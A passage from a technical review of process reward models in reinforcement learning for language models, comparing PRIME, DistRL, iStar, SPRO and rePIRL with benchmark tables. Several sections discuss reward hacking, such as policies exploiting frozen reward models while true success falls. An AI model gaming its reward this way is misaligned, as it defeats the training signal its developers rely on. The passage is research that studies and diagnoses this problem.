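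Gao and colleagues' general settings include a similar filter, which samples 512 prompts and keeps 256 that have both correct and incorrect rollouts. Their Llama-3.2-1B policies solved fewer than 8 per cent of problems during training. Even if every problem were equally hard, at least one of four attempts would succeed on at most 27 per cent of prompts, or about 140 of the 512, which is too few to fill the batch. Either the batches were smaller than planned, or they contained many prompts on which every rollout was wrong.

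If the ablation used these settings, all-wrong prompts are a plausible cause of the collapse, and PRIME's filter had probably prevented it by removing them. The results on Qwen3-0.6B support this explanation. That policy solved about 23 per cent of problems, enough for the filter to fill a batch, and updates without rebalancing did no obvious damage. It averaged 15.4 per cent on five maths benchmarks without rebalancing, 16.7 with it, and 14.5 when trained on the verifier alone. Gao and colleagues did not test the filter separately, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

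The collapse happened with the prefix-value model, not with the kind of reward model that PRIME uses. When Gao and colleagues updated an ordinary implicit PRM online with the same Llama model, apparently without rebalancing, the policy reached 4.5 per cent, slightly above the 4.2 per cent of the verifier-only run.

The prefix-value loss is probably more sensitive to a large number of wrong answers. When an ordinary implicit PRM gives a wrong response a total of −3, the implied probability that the response is wrong is 95 per cent, so the loss pushes the total down with a strength of only 0.05. At a score of −3, the prefix-value loss still pushes with a strength of 0.88, because the score has not passed the margin at −5. With $\beta = 10$, reaching −5 means making the tokens of a wrong response about 40 per cent less probable on average than under the reference model. Many of those tokens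 also occur in correct solutions.

Gao and colleagues plot the verifier's reward and the reward model's accuracy for these runs, but their ablation, like PRIME's, does not show the implicit reward that the policies received. Balanced updating may therefore have outperformed freezing because it prevented exploitation, or because it kept the scores current for a policy that was not exploiting anything.

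### What the policies gained

The next table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. GRPO is a standard algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same prompt.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO, verifier only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
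| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with an implicit PRM | 13.3 | – | 4.5 | – |
| GRPO with prefix values | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with prefix values | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than the verifier alone on the Qwen models and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on the Llama models. The PRIME paper had reported a lead of several points. Wu and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared PRIME with a verifier-only run. In mathematics, PRIME trailed by 1.8 points on Qwen2.5-3B and led by 0.9 on Qwen3-4B. In coding, it led by 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-3B and trailed by 4.4 on Qwen3-4B. Both groups were testing PRIME against their own methods and had less reason to tune it, but the gain does not carry over to every model and task.

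On Qwen3-0.6B, PRIME scored 1.9 points higher than GRPO with an implicit PRM. Both used the same kind of reward, but they turn token rewards into advantages differently. This difference mattered more than whether PRIME used a process reward at all, so it is hard to judge a reward model from a policy's final accuracy.

Prefix values helped more consistently. GRPO with prefix values beat the verifier-only run on all four models, though by only 0.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B. DistRL, the method in the last row, also updates tokens that the policy did not sample if the policy gave them a probability of at least 0.1. On average, 1.33 tokens per position pass this threshold, and together they account for 96 per cent of the probability. The threshold excludes tokens like C in the three-token example from this extra update, but the policy can still sample such a token and receive its reward.

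Gao and colleagues report both the log-ratio reward and accuracy in one comparison. On all four models, DistRL earned a higher average reward per token than GRPO and solved slightly more problems during training. On Qwen3-0.6B, for example, the average log-ratio was −0.140 with DistRL and −0.181 with GRPO, and accuracy was 23.5 per cent and 23.0 per cent respectively. Reward and accuracy moved together, so the comparison shows no exploitation, although averages over a whole run could hide a late divergence between the two.

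### A reference model that moves

All the rewards in PRIME's main experiment use the starting model as the reference. Gao and colleagues tested DistRL with this fixed reference and with a moving one, the policy that generated the current batch. The moving reference raised average accuracy from 15.2 to 16.7 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8 to 4.8 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B.

The paper attributes the gain to lower variance. An average under the starting model is hard to estimate from the current policy's rollouts, because the estimate must reweight every token by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and a few of these weights can become huge. But the prefix-value loss only evaluates log-ratios on sampled text and never calculates such an average, so this argument does not apply to it directly.

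The algebra suggests another explanation. A moving reference makes training resemble on-policy distillation from a teacher that the verifier keeps correcting, so a token's reward shrinks as the policy gives that token more probability. This effect should matter most for immediate rewards, which DistRL uses for the tokens it did not sample. PRIME also adds up later rewards, which may be why Cui and colleagues saw little difference between the two references.

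Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, also divide by the latest policy. Their method, iStar, trains agents on tasks that take many steps, such as finding and buying a product on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. It ranks the agent's attempts by outcome and uses the DPO loss to update the reward model on pairs of good and bad attempts. It then gives each step one reward, the log-ratio of everything the agent wrote in that step.

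On WebShop, iStar completed an average of 86.5 per cent of tasks over three runs, compared with 81.5 for PRIME and 77.4 for the same algorithm with outcome rewards only. PRIME learned about as fast as iStar at first, but its performance then stalled and fluctuated sharply. The comparison doesn't show how much the moving reference contributed, because iStar also uses a different loss and rewards whole steps.

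In iStar's runs, the step reward rose early and task success followed. The rollouts come from the same policy that supplies the log-ratio's denominator, so the expected log-ratio is minus the KL divergence of that policy from the reward model and can't exceed zero. A rising reward therefore means that the two models have become more alike, which is a sign of good training only if the reward model is right.

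### The policy as its own reward model

One can also replace the numerator. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, use no separate reward model. In their method, SPRO, the reward for a token is the log-ratio of the current policy to the starting model:

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

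Any language model is the optimal policy for some reward function, so they argue that the policy can assign credit to its own tokens. But that reward function need not be one that anybody wants. The numerator of the log-ratio changes at every step, yet the verifier influences it only through the policy's own training.

SPRO's reward, averaged over the policy's own text, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. A KL penalty would subtract this quantity. Adding it rewards the policy for moving further from the reference model in whatever direction it is already moving.

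The plain version of the method failed as one would expect. Wu and colleagues combined the log-ratio with PRIME's way of computing the baseline, and accuracy fell from 35.6 per cent at step 120 to 11.4 at step 160. Response length and entropy also became erratic. Two changes made training stable:

| Version | Accuracy by training step |
|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 35.6 at step 120, 11.4 at step 160 |
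| Log-ratios added up from the start of the response | 38.4 at step 400, 11.1 at step 412 |
| The same, compared only with other responses at the same position (SPRO) | 38.5 at step 412, 39.9 at step 596 |

The first change replaces future rewards with the rewards received so far, including the current token's. The earlier rewards act as a baseline and cancel on average, leaving only the current token's log-ratio. This removes the policy's incentive to write more text to earn rewards on later tokens.

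A length effect remains if the trainer compares these running totals with one average for the whole group. The totals tend to grow with position, so late tokens look better because they are late. SPRO instead compares each total only with the other responses' totals at the same position. When only one response reaches a position, its process advantage there is zero.

With both changes, SPRO averaged 36.6 per cent on seven maths and coding benchmarks after 432 steps, compared with 33.4 for PRIME and 32.3 for GRPO. Its responses were almost a third shorter than GRPO's, and it matched PRIME's accuracy with 15 per cent of the GPU time. Nearly half of its lead over PRIME came from one benchmark, OlympiadBench. The advantage was smaller in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where SPRO beat PRIME by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 points on three base models and trailed it by 0.6 on Llama-3.2-3B.

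Wu and colleagues say SPRO prevents reward hacking, citing the policy's entropy, which stays high while PRIME's collapses. But entropy can fall without exploitation. They do not plot the log-ratio reward against accuracy, so the plain version's collapse could come from exploitation, instability or both. Either way, training can still fail when the log-ratio reward changes at every step.

### Scores for tokens and scores for turns

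Updating a reward model at every step can also make its token scores inconsistent between steps. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in conversations between a language model and a simulated user. They updated an implicit PRM online, with a fixed reference model, and regularly rescored the same 400 conversations with it.

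The rewards for individual tokens kept changing during training. In a maths tutoring example, words such as "with" and "please" received high rewards at some stages and not at others. But when Wang and colleagues added up the token rewards within each of the model's turns, the ranking of the turns settled early. The first turn in the tutoring example, in which the model asked for missing information, ranked highest from step 20 onwards.

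This fits the earlier finding that the loss determines total reward much better than its division among tokens, since shifts of reward from one token to another cancel in a turn's total. But part of the contrast may come from Wang and colleagues' use of rank correlations, because tiny changes can reorder tokens when many have rewards close to zero.

The turn scores also agreed with human judgment. Three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the implicit reward matched 47 of the 64 choices. Random guessing would match about 16.

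The total implicit reward ranked conversations in roughly the right order, but its scale relative to the real outcome kept changing during training. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a normalised version that uses the implicit rewards only to divide the real outcome among the turns. If the shares of two turns are 0.7 and 0.3 and the conversation earns an outcome of 0.8, the turns receive 0.56 and 0.24. The rewards always add up to the real outcome, so the policy can't increase their total by exploiting the implicit PRM.

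The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other rollouts as its baseline. The document score measures overlap with a target text.

| Reward | Maths tutoring | Document writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| PRIME (token rewards) | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Turn rewards | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
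| Normalised turn rewards | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The normalised version did best on all three tasks. Because its total can't grow with the implicit reward, its gains must come from better credit assignment, as with the version of RTO that subtracts the log-ratio total at the end of a response.

In the paper, PRIME's policies produced longer texts than the outcome-only policies in seven of nine comparisons across three tasks and three algorithms, despite a small length penalty. In document writing, their texts were 1.8 to 3.1 times as long and scored higher with all three algorithms. The extra length therefore does not show exploitation here, although in the GRPO run the texts were about three times as long for a gain of only 0.2 points.

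iStar's ablation also favours larger units. On WebShop, it completed 89.1 per cent of tasks with one reward per step and 82.0 per cent with one per token. In the visual puzzle game Sokoban, the figures were 93.0 and 89.1. Liu and colleagues ran each version once. The token version's 82.0 is close to PRIME's 81.5, which suggests that the moving reference contributed less to iStar's lead than the grouping into steps.

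### Explicit reward models, frozen and updated

PRIME, iStar and Gao and colleagues' method all train the policy on the real outcome as well as the implicit reward. rePIRL is a harder test of a learned reward because the policy receives no other reward, but its reward is not a log-ratio. Wu and colleagues instead train an explicit reward model, a language model with an added output head that scores each token. It learns to score expert solutions higher than the policy's failed attempts. The expert solutions include those written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, and the policy's own correct solutions. Training alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy.

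Wu and colleagues trained one policy, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without any outcome reward. It improved by 13.6 per cent on MATH-500 and also did better on the two other benchmarks they tested. The verifier may still have influenced training indirectly, since the standard algorithm uses it to decide which of the policy's solutions count as expert examples. The run was also short, at about 110 batches per subject (two passes over 7,000 problems in batches of 128). The result shows that a policy can learn from an updated reward alone for that long, but there is no matching run with the same reward model frozen.

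In another experiment, Wu and colleagues froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH dataset. With no outcome reward, this policy performed about as well as one trained with the verifier. They also penalized answers in the wrong format to limit reward hacking. So the frozen reward worked in this run, but with a safeguard against at least one way of exploiting it.

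A frozen explicit reward model also failed in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, where an agent's success rate on a text-based household game fell from 82 to 70 per cent after 400 training steps while its process reward kept rising. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not help detect the problem, because all their scores rose. Retraining the reward model between rounds helped. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9 to 73.9 per cent with the first reward model. The researchers then collected fresh rollouts from each new policy and trained the next reward model on them, and the success rate rose to 85.8 and then 88.1 per cent. The reward model stayed frozen within each round, so occasional updates were enough here.

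*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two frozen explicit reward models trained from the same base model on the same solutions. One learned from human labels for each step, the other from labels that a language model had judged plausible. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the scores of the model with human labels, the run collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With the other reward model, the same policy completed training with no sign of hacking. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B exploited both reward models in the ways described earlier. Adding a verifier's reward on a tenth of the data did not reliably prevent hacking.

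Explicit reward models are exploited too, and they contain no log-ratio, so the log-ratio form can't be necessary for exploitation. Freezing the reward model is a more likely cause. The household game is good evidence for this, because the agent got worse with an old reward model and improved again with new ones. But rePIRL and the unsupervised reward model show that freezing doesn't always lead to failure within a run. Updating doesn't always prevent failure either. Plain updates ruined Gao and colleagues' prefix-value model, and SPRO's plain log-ratio failed even though it changed at every step.

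The form of the reward may affect how a policy fails more than whether the reward model is frozen. A reward model that scores steps can lead a policy to write one enormous step, whereas in theory a log-ratio reward favours rare tokens and extra text. None of these papers trained both kinds of reward model on the same rollouts and ran each of them frozen and updated, which would be necessary to separate the effects of form and freezing.
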